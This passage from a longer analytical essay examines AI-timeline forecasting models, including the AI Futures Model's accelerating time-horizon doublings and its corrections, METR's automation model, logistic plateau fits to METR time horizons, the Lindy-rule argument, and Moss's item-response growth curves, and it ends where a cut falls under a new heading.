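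The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who changes the present horizon should also change T. It argued that the difficulty of a doubling depends on the level already reached, so a forecaster who starts lower on the curve should start with slower doublings. There are 36 doublings between 15 nanoseconds and 15 minutes. If we work backwards at d = 0.9, the first would take 16 years, and the limit would be more than 160 years away.

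This answers the objection, but it also means that T and d can't be chosen separately from the present horizon, and that T should fall as the horizon grows. After four doublings, T should be a third shorter. The early evidence didn't show this, though it was weak because it came from only two data points. The 80% horizon went from 15 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to 26 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August, a doubling time of about 7 months.

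titotal also argued that there was little reason to expect this particular curve, since other accelerating curves fit the past equally well and stay finite. The reply relies mostly on theory. Since time horizons are relative to people, an AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite one. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. The reply adds that going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes more of the same planning and error correction, while going from one minute to two takes new specialised knowledge.

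titotal's example of what this implies is hard to accept. On the median curve, the horizon goes from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks, which is too short for developers to gather much new data or compute. The theoretical argument does make a value of d below 1 plausible in the long run. It doesn't show that d is constant, that it is near 0.9, or that the acceleration had begun when the horizon was 15 minutes. Lifland's own intuition was that it would become substantial somewhere between weeks and months. Some tasks may be further along. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that on software tasks whose results are easy to check, AI systems have already entered this regime because they can keep finding and fixing their own mistakes.

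The most damaging objection concerned how much AI tools speed up AI research. titotal ran the model backwards and found that it made AI progress in 2025 about 66% faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. The discrepancy came from a bug in how the code increased the research speed multiplier from 1.1 to 8.5. The code used equal proportional steps, which put the multiplier at 3.1 halfway and let it fall below 1 in the past. A value below 1 would mean that AI tools had once slowed researchers down. Lifland had meant to apply the steps to the multiplier minus one, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a multiplier of 1.9 halfway and never lets it fall below 1. Correcting this alone delayed the median by nine months.

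A reader of the critique objected that a wider lognormal prior on the doubling time makes the median forecast earlier. The accelerating runs have 45% of the probability and mostly finish first, so the overall median falls among the fastest constant-rate runs, and a wider prior makes those runs finish even earlier.

Under Lifland's 10-year requirement, leaving out research help, the forecast median would be 77 months if every run had a doubling time of exactly 4.7 months, the median of a lognormal prior with that 80% interval. With Lifland and Jurkovic's prior, it is 60 months. So the reader was right that uncertainty about the doubling time brings the median forward, here by 17 months. But doubling the prior's width on a logarithmic scale leaves the median at about 61 months, because slow accelerating runs then offset the fast constant-rate ones. The wider prior mainly affects the early tail,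 moving the 10th percentile from 26 months to 15.

None of this is a reason to avoid lognormal priors. The median is sensitive because the accelerating runs have 45% of the probability, just under half. If they had 51%, the median with a fixed doubling time would drop from 77 months to 39.

The model's second version starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which the best system then scored about 0.6. It estimates when AI will reach 1.5, roughly the level of the best human, and then adds time for the skills RE-Bench doesn't test. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve to past scores, using a normal prior for its ceiling with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.25. That prior gives only a 2% chance that the ceiling is below 1.5. They reported that moving the ceiling by 0.25 changed the date by about half a year. titotal pointed out that with a ceiling of 1.4, AI would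 never reach 1.5, and that a fit with no assumed ceiling showed scores already levelling off.

The reply to this is convincing because it rests on independent evidence about the ceiling. Reference solutions score 1.0, so a fit that levels off below that must be wrong, and METR's estimates of the best achievable scores average about 1.7. The fit had little influence anyway, because each forecaster entered a date for reaching 1.5 by hand. Jurkovic's 80% interval for that date ended in November 2026 and Lifland's in January 2031.

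titotal also found that a widely shared graph of the *AI 2027* forecast didn't come from the model. The organisation had drawn a separate curve, intending each doubling to be 15% faster than the last, and members then compared new AI systems with it. The organisation accepted the criticism. A new system that lands on a hand-drawn curve says nothing about whether the model's ranges are right.

Corrections from titotal, another critic and the organisation itself moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Almost none of this shift came from new measurements of AI systems. The largest change came in May 2025, when Lifland rewrote the equations for how research effort turns into progress, which moved the median by 13 months. Giving d a range instead of a single value added only about a month.

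### From calendar time to effective compute

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) introduced the replacement, the AI Futures Model. The model's main milestone is the automated coder, an AI that can do all of a leading company's coding without human programmers.

In this model, each doubling of the time horizon requires d times as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as the one before. The April model similarly measured progress in months at the 2024 pace. The new one simulates what determines the pace, including the compute available for training and experiments, the number of researchers, and the help they get from AI.

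In the new model, the shrinking doublings still add up to a finite total, but that total is now measured in effective compute rather than time. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year and the horizon doubles every 5.5 months at first. The first doubling then takes 0.46 orders of magnitude of effective compute. With d at 0.92, Lifland's median for the new model, all the doublings from now on require 5.7 orders of magnitude, so the horizon becomes infinite at about 500,000 times the present effective compute. A prior on d therefore implies a prior on how much effective compute is needed to reach an infinite horizon. Reaching it takes 5.7 years if effective compute keeps growing at the same rate, 8.5 years if the growth rate halves after three years, and 4.4 years if AI help with research doubles the rate at that point.

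Lifland used his experience of coding projects to estimate how hard successive doublings would be, then looked at what the estimates implied for d, and arrived at 0.92. The estimates also suggested that the curve accelerates too early, while horizons are still short. He tried other curves but found none that was as simple and fitted his intuitions better, so he kept the old one. Values of d as low as 0.7 fitted past data badly, so the data helped rule out extreme acceleration, but they could do little to distinguish 0.92 from 1.

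With every input at its median, the new model puts a superhuman coder in December 2031. The April model had put it in January 2027 with accelerating doublings. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the difference of five years:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI research help | about 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | about 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | about 1 year |
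| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | about 1 year |

Only the last row reflects new horizon data. The 80% horizon had grown more slowly than the old median inputs implied, which accounts for 0.6 years of the five-year change. The rest came from better equations and new judgments about inputs, so a forecaster who kept the April model and correctly updated it on every new measurement would have missed most of the change.

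That favours replacing a model by hand, because the April model didn't account for shortages of compute for research experiments. The breakdown also shows how much of the new date depends on the forecasters' judgment.

### One parameter worth two decades

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, tested the new model with a constant doubling time. With his other inputs unchanged, the forecast date for the automated coder was 2034, five years later than with accelerating doublings. When he also shortened the doubling time to about 4 months, in line with the recent trend, the date moved to 2030. A shorter doubling time could therefore offset most of the effect of removing the acceleration, so a forecaster can't tell from the date alone which assumption produced it.

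The sensitivity is greater over the whole range of d. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 research note, changing d alone can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The model assumes that compute growth slows in the 2030s, which probably contributes to this. When d is close to 1, the horizon still has many difficult doublings left by the time compute growth slows, and each of them then takes longer.

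Data may not narrow this range soon. A recent speed-up could be the start of a steadily accelerating curve or a single step to a faster exponential. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that two straight trend lines predicted the data best on three of four measures. In December 2025, Kokotajlo leaned towards the single step, because other benchmarks had sped up at the same time and there is no theoretical reason for those to accelerate indefinitely. He attributed the change to developers rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, and expected growth to fall back towards its long-run rate.

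The METR note responds to the problem by leaving time horizons out. Its model has 8 parameters, against 33 in the AI Futures Model, and forecasts the share f of AI research work that AI systems can do:

ln(f ÷ (1 − f)) = v × ln(effective compute ÷ E)

Here E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the work, and v measures how quickly that share, f, rises with further compute. People do the rest of the work, and since AI works much faster, they are the bottleneck. If AI does half the work, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles effective research labour, and if AI does 99%, the same effect multiplies it by 100. More research raises algorithmic efficiency, which raises effective compute and therefore f.

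The median date for 99% automation is late 2032 if compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. The note makes three assumptions that its author considers conservative: no accelerating time horizons, no full automation, and no way to substitute automated tasks for those that still need people.

Every parameter has a triangular prior, which peaks inside a range, falls to zero at both ends, and gives no probability to anything outside it. The author describes the values as educated guesses. The prior for 1/v runs from 1.5 to 4.2. This range is wider than it looks, because going from 50% to 99% automation takes about 1,000 times as much effective compute at the lower end and about 240 million times as much at the upper end.

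The note also claims that any reasonable model will predict AI systems better than human researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. The bounds matter more for this claim. In the note's simulations, dates after 2036 require both 1/v above 3.6 and strongly diminishing returns to research. If the prior for 1/v peaks in the middle of its range, values above 3.6 have only a 10% chance. Raising the lower bound to 2.1, as one of the author's colleagues would have done, increases that chance to 16%.

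Leaving out d makes the forecast less erratic, but assuming that horizons play no part is also a choice, and it rules out the very early dates that a d of 0.9 would allow. The better argument for the simpler model is that researchers can measure its inputs. They can run trials of how much AI speeds up real work and count how many tasks AI takes over each year, whereas nobody can measure a 1,000-year time horizon.

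### The revisions of April and August 2026

The table gives the median dates for an automated coder.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain the April change. Kokotajlo lowered his median for the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5, because METR's revised task set showed a faster trend, three newly tested systems had stayed on that trend, and they had re-examined the older data. With d at 0.92 and steady growth in effective compute, going from 5.5 to 4 months brings the limit forward by 19 months, which is about as much as the forecast medians moved.

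This revision is the closest to a Bayesian update. Growth was faster than expected, and the estimate moved towards the new data without reaching METR's figure of about 3 months for the period since 2024. But the forecasters chose the new medians themselves rather than calculating them from a stated prior and likelihood, so nobody can check whether the medians moved too far or not far enough. Part of the faster trend also came from METR's change of task set.

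At the same time, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from 3 years to 1 year, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at a constant 4 months each. Watching a system do useful work does provide some evidence about how much capability the job requires, but the same system's measured horizon had already shortened the estimated doubling time. If it impressed him mainly because it could handle longer tasks, he counted part of the evidence twice.

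By August the forecasters had decided that time horizons were a poor way to define the goal. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and that disagreement about acceleration leads to vastly different dates. They added two other measures and gave the most weight to coding uplift, or how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it.

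In a simplified version of this method, uplift minus one, which is the part of the speed that AI adds, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The choice of final level now matters much less than it did for time horizons. Using the full model's required uplift of 32 instead of 20 delays the date by less than four months. The present level matters more. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, and Anthropic staff had reported an average of 4. With the other inputs unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 delays the date to spring 2030, while 4 brings it forward to September 2027, though trials can narrow that range.

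The estimate of how fast uplift grows is weaker. It relies on surveys in which Anthropic employees reported an uplift of 1.25 and then, seven months later, 4. If those figures are taken literally, uplift minus one doubled every two months. Claude Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's trend at the time of the second survey, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo raised it to 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. People probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but a constant bias affects the doubling time less than it affects the level of uplift.

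The other new measure is the revenue of the leading AI company. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters used a median of five- to sevenfold because they expected growth to slow. They may well be right, but they based the lower figure on judgment rather than on the revenue data.

All three measures gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves only a little weight, because he chose the inputs for all three and ran them through the same model of compute and research. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their views, although they mostly avoided looking at results while choosing. Lifland, however, looked at the simplified uplift results before setting his inputs.

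The August update replaced the measure the forecasters used to judge how close AI was to the goal, a change that no calculation with time horizons could have produced. The change was sensible because the old measure had an almost unlimited range for the final scale. The forecasters also widened some of the model's output by hand. Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80% to allow for factors the model leaves out, much as Cotra had reserved 10% of the probability in 2020.

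### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 1.74.

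Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. In response, they kept the model and its priors and applied Bayes' rule by selecting the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate. This was possible only because the prior had a soft tail, since a cap at 1.5 would have left no histories to select.

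In the selected histories, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher, which would make human AI researchers obsolete, was February 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given this milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The median moved later when the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026. Simpler extrapolations that leave out further help from AI mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. After weighing this evidence, all the forecasters expected the milestone in 2027.

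The February date was calculated as if the speed-up were known to be 1.7, but METR's range was wide. Suppose a forecaster's prior for the speed-up is lognormal, with a median of 1.2 and a 4% chance of 1.7 or more. Suppose also that METR's range is an 80% interval, which becomes 1.2 to 2.4 after allowing for AI's share of the acceleration. The posterior median is then about 1.4. The forecaster should move all the way to 1.7 only if they have other evidence or no longer trust their prior.

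The model's 4% probability for a 1.7-fold speed-up is too low if the model underestimates how much extra labour speeds up progress. It assumes that a large increase in labour produces only a modest increase in progress, and other researchers disagree about how large the increase must be. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that overall progress would double if staff worked about 5 times faster, and Redwood understands the AI Futures Model to require about 8 times. Anthropic's own estimate implies about 40 times. METR's figure is for progress itself, so it doesn't depend on how labour converts into progress.

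Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the model's error, including wrong parameters and wrong equations, but reached no firm conclusion. The cause affects how far the median forecast of February 2027 can be trusted. Selecting the histories that match November's speed-up is a reasonable correction if only the parameters were wrong. But if the equations were wrong, those histories may match the speed-up for the wrong reasons and become inaccurate again afterwards.

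## A plateau fitted to AI time horizons in February 2026

In the AI Futures Project's models, time horizons can grow without limit. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth was already slowing. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons and found an inflection point, where the curve is at half its ceiling, on 6 June 2025. This implied that horizons would at most double from their June 2025 level.

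### The ceiling behind the curve

Written in terms of the date of its inflection point, t₀, the curve for the horizon H is

H(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where K is again the ceiling and r the early growth rate. Ge and colleagues used 15 AI systems. METR's original data contain exactly 15 record-setting systems up to OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025, and the web page *AI Doubling Rate* lists their horizons, which run from 2.4 seconds for GPT-2 to 2.3 hours for GPT-5. With t₀ fixed at 6 June 2025, the curve that best fits those 15 horizons has a ceiling of about 205 minutes, or 3.4 hours.

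The data barely constrain this number. A curve with its inflection point moved to mid-July 2025 fits about equally well and raises the ceiling to roughly 230 minutes. METR gives this sensitivity as a reason not to fit a logistic curve.

### Squared errors in minutes

METR fits its trend line to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of 20% counts the same for every system. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizons themselves. A 20% error is about 28 minutes for GPT-5 and about 1 minute for the first version of GPT-4. After squaring, the GPT-5 error counts about 650 times as much.

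If the curve missed all 15 systems by the same percentage, the last four (o3, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, all released between April and August 2025) would contribute 89% of the total squared error. The early systems have practically no influence on the fit. The refitted S-curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of less than a thousandth of a second, which is thousands of times too short but adds almost nothing to the total error.

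Squared error in minutes suits data whose errors are about the same number of minutes for every model, but METR's errors grow with the horizon. METR's 95% interval on the original tasks is 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for the first GPT-4 and 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5, so both are uncertain by roughly a factor of two in either direction. A fit in minutes therefore gives the most weight to the measurements with the largest errors.

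The paper compared the average squared errors of its model and METR's exponential on the raw horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair, because METR's line minimises a different error, and all the errors are measured on data used in the fitting. Refitting both kinds of curve to the 15 horizons shows how much this affects the comparison.

| Curve | Fitted to | Typical error | Forecast for 24 November 2025 |
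|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 6.6 months | Logarithms | 17 minutes | 134 minutes |
| Exponential, doubling every 4.8 months | Raw minutes | 7 minutes | 215 minutes |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 205 minutes | Raw minutes | 6 minutes | 160 minutes |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error. The S-curve looks far better than the exponential in the first row, but nearly all of that advantage comes from fitting raw minutes. An exponential fitted to raw minutes does almost as well with one fewer unknown. The remaining one-minute difference is tiny compared with METR's measurement errors.

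Giving recent systems more weight can be reasonable. The pace of growth had changed, and the exponential fitted to raw minutes captured more of that change than the one fitted to logarithms. But the extra weight also meant that a few measurements from one summer could decide whether the curve seemed to be flattening. The horizon grew from 94 minutes for o3 in April to 138 minutes for GPT-5 in August, a doubling time of 6.7 months, which is close to METR's long-run figure. This looked like a slowdown only because the horizon had jumped from 56 to 94 minutes in the seven weeks before o3.

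Neither minutes nor their logarithms are a perfect scale for capability. Most of the progress from early 2023 to late 2024 fell between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises in that range, so the horizons overstate this progress. Correcting for this would make the progress of 2025 look faster by comparison, which is evidence against a plateau in that year.

### Two systems that were already available

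METR had published horizons for two newer systems before the paper appeared. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was released on 19 November 2025 and had a horizon of 173 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 followed five days later with a horizon of 289 minutes, and METR added it to its results page on 19 December.

Without these two data points, the best-fitting ceiling is 3.4 hours. Adding them to the other 15 removes the plateau, even with squared errors in raw minutes. The fit then improves steadily as the assumed ceiling rises, and the best curve is an exponential that doubles about every 4.4 months.

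Changing the tasks has a similar effect. On the enlarged task set that METR introduced in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon is 214 minutes, so one of the systems used in the fit was already above the fitted ceiling. The slow growth over the summer also disappears, because the new horizons rise from 121 minutes for o3 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, a doubling time of about 4.5 months.

| System | Horizon | 95% interval | Multiple of the fitted ceiling |
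|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, enlarged task set | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original tasks | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, enlarged task set | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 3.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a work week | not reported | about 12 |

The intervals for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 include the 3.4-hour ceiling, so those measurements alone couldn't refute it. The measurement for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added on 20 February 2026, did refute it, since even the lower end of the interval that Cotra quotes is well above the ceiling. The model's exact horizon is much less certain, and METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

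The last row comes from METR's November update, as reported by Faisal. METR had added much longer tasks by then, so the multiple of 12 compares results from different task sets. Even so, the difference is too large for the change of tasks to plausibly explain it. ErnestScribbler estimated that a systematic error in the human task times could shift all the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Growth on tasks with checkable answers doesn't rule out a plateau in other kinds of work. The November update also included tasks that depend on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, AI systems designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, AI systems scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results show that AI systems are weaker at such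 work, but one round of tests can't show whether they have stopped improving at it.

### Base ability times reasoning ability

The paper's second model has a better rationale than the simple S-curve. It treats capability as the product of two abilities, each with its own S-curve. Base ability comes from the underlying language model, and reasoning ability comes from training it to work through a problem before answering. The estimated inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning ability. The first date is shortly after OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024.

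The second date was four months after the paper appeared. Data from before an inflection point provide little information about the ceiling, so the estimate must have depended heavily on the model's priors and the assumed shape of the curve.

Multiplying logistic curves also restricts the model to predicting a falling growth rate. On a logarithmic scale, a product's growth rate is the sum of its factors' growth rates. A logistic curve's growth rate falls from the start because it is proportional to the share of the ceiling not yet reached, so the product's growth rate must fall too. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of identical S-curves that begin to level off one after another. The product's growth rate drops by one step each time another factor levels off, until growth stops.

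A speed-up such as the one in 2024 therefore needs a new factor in the product. Reasoning is a natural candidate, and it explains why growth could accelerate while the older methods were giving smaller gains. But the model allows no third factor. Once both abilities have passed their inflection points, each can at most double, so their product can grow less than fourfold after June 2026.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model has the plateau built in unless there is a significant breakthrough. They write that whether to expect another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning is a question for experts in the field. In terms of prior ranges, the model puts a hard bound of two on the number of factors, so the data can only show when the existing factors will run out, not whether something will replace them.

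The two-ability model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened. Reported time horizons instead grew much faster than the exponential. The exponential in the first row of the earlier table reaches about 5 hours in July 2026, a level Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached in November 2025. By November 2026 the exponential reaches about 8 hours, while the reported time horizon was about a work week.

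This outcome counts against the dates and the assumption of only two factors, but it doesn't refute the idea that AI progress is made up of successive S-curves. Developers may have found a third source of improvement, or reasoning may have had a much higher ceiling than the model estimated. The horizons alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### The caveat and the later version

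Ge and colleagues say they aren't offering a rigorous forecast and mainly want to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are. They call their approach a compelling alternative rather than a definitive rebuttal, and say it will be critical to check which models forecast progress more accurately as new data arrive. Their curves have done worse on that test than the exponential they criticised.

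The general point that such forecasts are fragile holds up better. An exponential fitted to the same 15 systems has a doubling time of 6.6 or 4.8 months, depending only on how one measures the errors. Over two years, those doubling times produce 12-fold and 32-fold growth, respectively. But this fragility is no reason to expect a slowdown in particular, and in this case the established forecast was too low.

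A later version appeared as a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Its title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, answers the question in the original title. The abstract still reports that the inflection point has passed and disclaims any rigorous forecast, and it adds a call for better methods of evaluating AI forecasts. The firmer title is hard to justify given the systems METR had measured by the spring.

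### Expecting a trend to last as long as it has lasted

In May 2026, Scott Alexander used the paper as the main example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that every exponential must eventually level off, but argues that this doesn't help predict when. He thinks forecasters should use what they know about the process or, if they don't understand it, fall back on Lindy's law, the rule that a process will probably continue for about as long as it already has.

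Alexander explains the rule with a geyser. Suppose a visitor who knows nothing about geysers reads on a sign that this one last erupted 10 minutes ago. An eruption within the next hour seems likely. If the last eruption was instead 100,000 years ago, an eruption within the next hour seems very unlikely, because the visitor would have had to arrive in the last hour of an extremely long wait.

To turn this into a formula, suppose that a trend lasts T years in total and that someone observes it at a random moment, when it is t years old. The fraction t ÷ T is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least s more years if T is at least t + s, which is the same as saying that t ÷ T is at most t ÷ (t + s). So

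chance of lasting at least s more years = t ÷ (t + s)

This is a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding a value falls as a power of that value. Setting the chance to one half gives s = t, so the median remaining life equals the current age. For the geyser that erupted 10 minutes ago, the chance of an eruption within the next hour is 1 − 10/70, or 86%.

Alexander dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. The essay gives a 22% chance (1 − 7/9) that the trend ends within two years. He admits he doesn't know what it would mean to assume a Pareto distribution for AI.

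The 22% depends on reading Lindy's law as a statement about the median. The essay also says that a trend lasts about as long again "on average", but under this formula the average remaining life is infinite, because a few trends last extremely long. Squaring the formula makes the average seven years, but it also raises the chance of the trend ending within two years to 40% and lowers the median remaining life to 2.9 years.

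Bayes' rule gives the same formula and makes its prior explicit. A log-uniform prior on the total duration T, with no upper bound, has density proportional to 1/T. The probability density of observing the trend at age t is also 1/T for every T longer than t, because the random moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the trend's life. Multiplying the two gives a posterior proportional to 1/T², which yields t ÷ (t + s). The 1/K² density for a ceiling works the same way.

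The forecast from this prior also depends on its range. If the forecaster is sure that no such trend lasts longer than 20 years in total, the chance that the trend ends within two years rises from 22% to 34%. With a 15-year limit, it rises to 42%. Choosing no upper bound favours long-lived trends.

### Choosing a start date

The rule needs a start date. The essay calls its own choice somewhat arbitrary and also mentions 2017 as a possible start. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* points to a break in early 2024, when the doubling time fell from about 7 months to 3.5 and a composite of other benchmarks also began rising about twice as fast. Someone who thinks reasoning models drive the current trend might count from September 2024.

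| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Median remaining life | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 9 years | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 7 years | 22% |
| Early 2024 | 2.3 years | 2.3 years | 47% |
| September 2024 | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 54% |

These dates describe different trends. Counting from 2019 treats any rapid exponential growth as one trend, while counting from 2024 is a way to estimate how long the faster pace will last. The faster pace could end without a plateau, and one projection in *METR Time Horizons* has growth returning to a 7-month doubling time by the end of 2026. A forecast of the horizon in 2028 has to account for both trends, because the horizon grows 116-fold in two years at a doubling time of 3.5 months, but 11-fold at 7 months.

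The rule also doesn't predict how a trend will end. Alexander applies it to the time until a trend "changes shape", and the change in early 2024 was a speed-up. If the next change could also be a speed-up, the chance that growth levels off within two years is lower than the figures in the last column.

The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful, because people don't choose at random when to analyse a trend. They may write about one because it has just become impressive, or because the latest few points look like a slowdown. The direction of the error depends on what draws their attention, so the formula can't correct for it.

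### What is known about the causes

The essay recommends the rule only to people who treat AI progress as a black box, and gives the aircraft speed record as a case where knowing more about the technology and its funding would have allowed a better forecast. The record rose as each generation of engines reached its limits and was replaced by a better one, until ramjets levelled off at about 3,500 km/h. An engineer could have calculated that limit, and an economist could have predicted that no government would pay for the next technology, but someone relying on the age of the trend would have missed both.

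We partly understand what could end the current trend in AI progress. If compute growth slows after 2028 because budgets stop rising, as some forecasters expect, the trend is most likely to slow around those years. Under the Lindy rule, the risk of a slowdown is instead highest now and falls as the trend gets older. AI systems that help with AI research could also end the trend, but by speeding progress up.

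These causes are better evidence than the trend's age, but they leave large gaps. Alexander notes that nobody knows how long researchers will keep finding new ways to generate training data, or why adding compute improves AI systems so regularly. The rule is most useful for checking predictions of an early plateau that don't name a cause. The simple S-curve was one such prediction, but the two-ability model did name causes and should be judged on its assumption that no others would follow.

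Alexander gives two other cases in which forecasters repeatedly expected a trend to flatten too soon. In the first, successive projections of solar power showed yearly additions levelling off, but actual additions kept growing. The essay attributes these projections to a "World Energy Organization", but WEO stands for the *World Energy Outlook*, published by the International Energy Agency. The agency describes them as scenarios based on stated policies, so they aren't straightforward forecasts. In the second, the United Nations kept projecting that falling birth rates would stabilise in countries where they continued to fall.

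Both cases resemble the early ceiling estimates that Sandberg and colleagues describe, which tend to place the turning point near the date of the forecast. But Alexander chose these cases because they failed, so they can't show how often predictions of a slowdown come true. Estimating that would require a sample of trends chosen without knowing how they ended, which the essay doesn't provide.

In *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, a critic of the essay asks why more people don't demand models that come with a statement, made in advance, of what would prove them wrong. The Lindy rule does badly by this standard, because a 22% chance that a trend ends within two years is compatible with the trend ending next year or lasting another decade. Only the rule's record over many trends could discredit it. The two-ability model came with a date after which its forecast would separate from the exponential,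 and within five months of that date the reported horizons were far above the forecast.

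## Four growth curves that fit the same data

Anyone who fits a trend to time horizons has to decide which shapes the trend may take. That list is a prior range too, because a shape left off it has a probability of zero. Take the curve

log₂ H = a + bt + ct²

where H is the horizon and t is time. With c at zero it is an ordinary exponential, and with c above zero each doubling takes less time than the one before. A forecaster who fits only an exponential has fixed c at exactly zero. Setting d to 1 in the AI Futures Model has the same effect, and Ge and colleagues made the opposite choice when they fitted only curves that flatten.

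In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four growth curves to the task results behind METR's time horizons, including models up to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025). The four curves fit the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### Tasks as exam questions

Moss's model comes from item-response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. A raw exam score depends on which questions a student happened to get, so the theory estimates the students and the questions together. In Moss's version, the chance that an AI completes a task is

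1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(θ − b)))

where θ is the AI's ability, b is the task's difficulty and k measures how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones.

A task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, plus a random amount for each task. The random amount is large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for an AI as a typical task 4.7 times as long. Ability follows a trend over release dates, plus a random amount for each AI, since systems released on the same day can differ. If ability rises linearly with release date, the horizon grows exponentially.

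The table gives the average date when each curve reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% credible intervals. Moss used 125 years as a possible requirement for the AI Futures Project's automated coder.

| Ability over time | Free parameters | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 to Mar 2032) |
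| Power law | 3 | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | 4 | almost never | almost never |

Going from one month to 125 years takes 10.6 doublings. These take 46 months on the linear curve, 29 on the power law and 25 on the quadratic. The linear interval for 125 years is 28 months wide, but a range that covers both the linear and the quadratic intervals is 63 months wide. Reporting only the linear result would leave out more than half of that uncertainty.

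The dates also imply that Moss's months are calendar months of about 730 hours. The linear curve doubles every 4.3 months, so it would rise from a horizon of a few hours in late 2025 to a working month of 167 hours well before September 2028. The AI Futures Project counts working time, and doing the same here would make the linear dates about nine months earlier.

### What the near-tie measures

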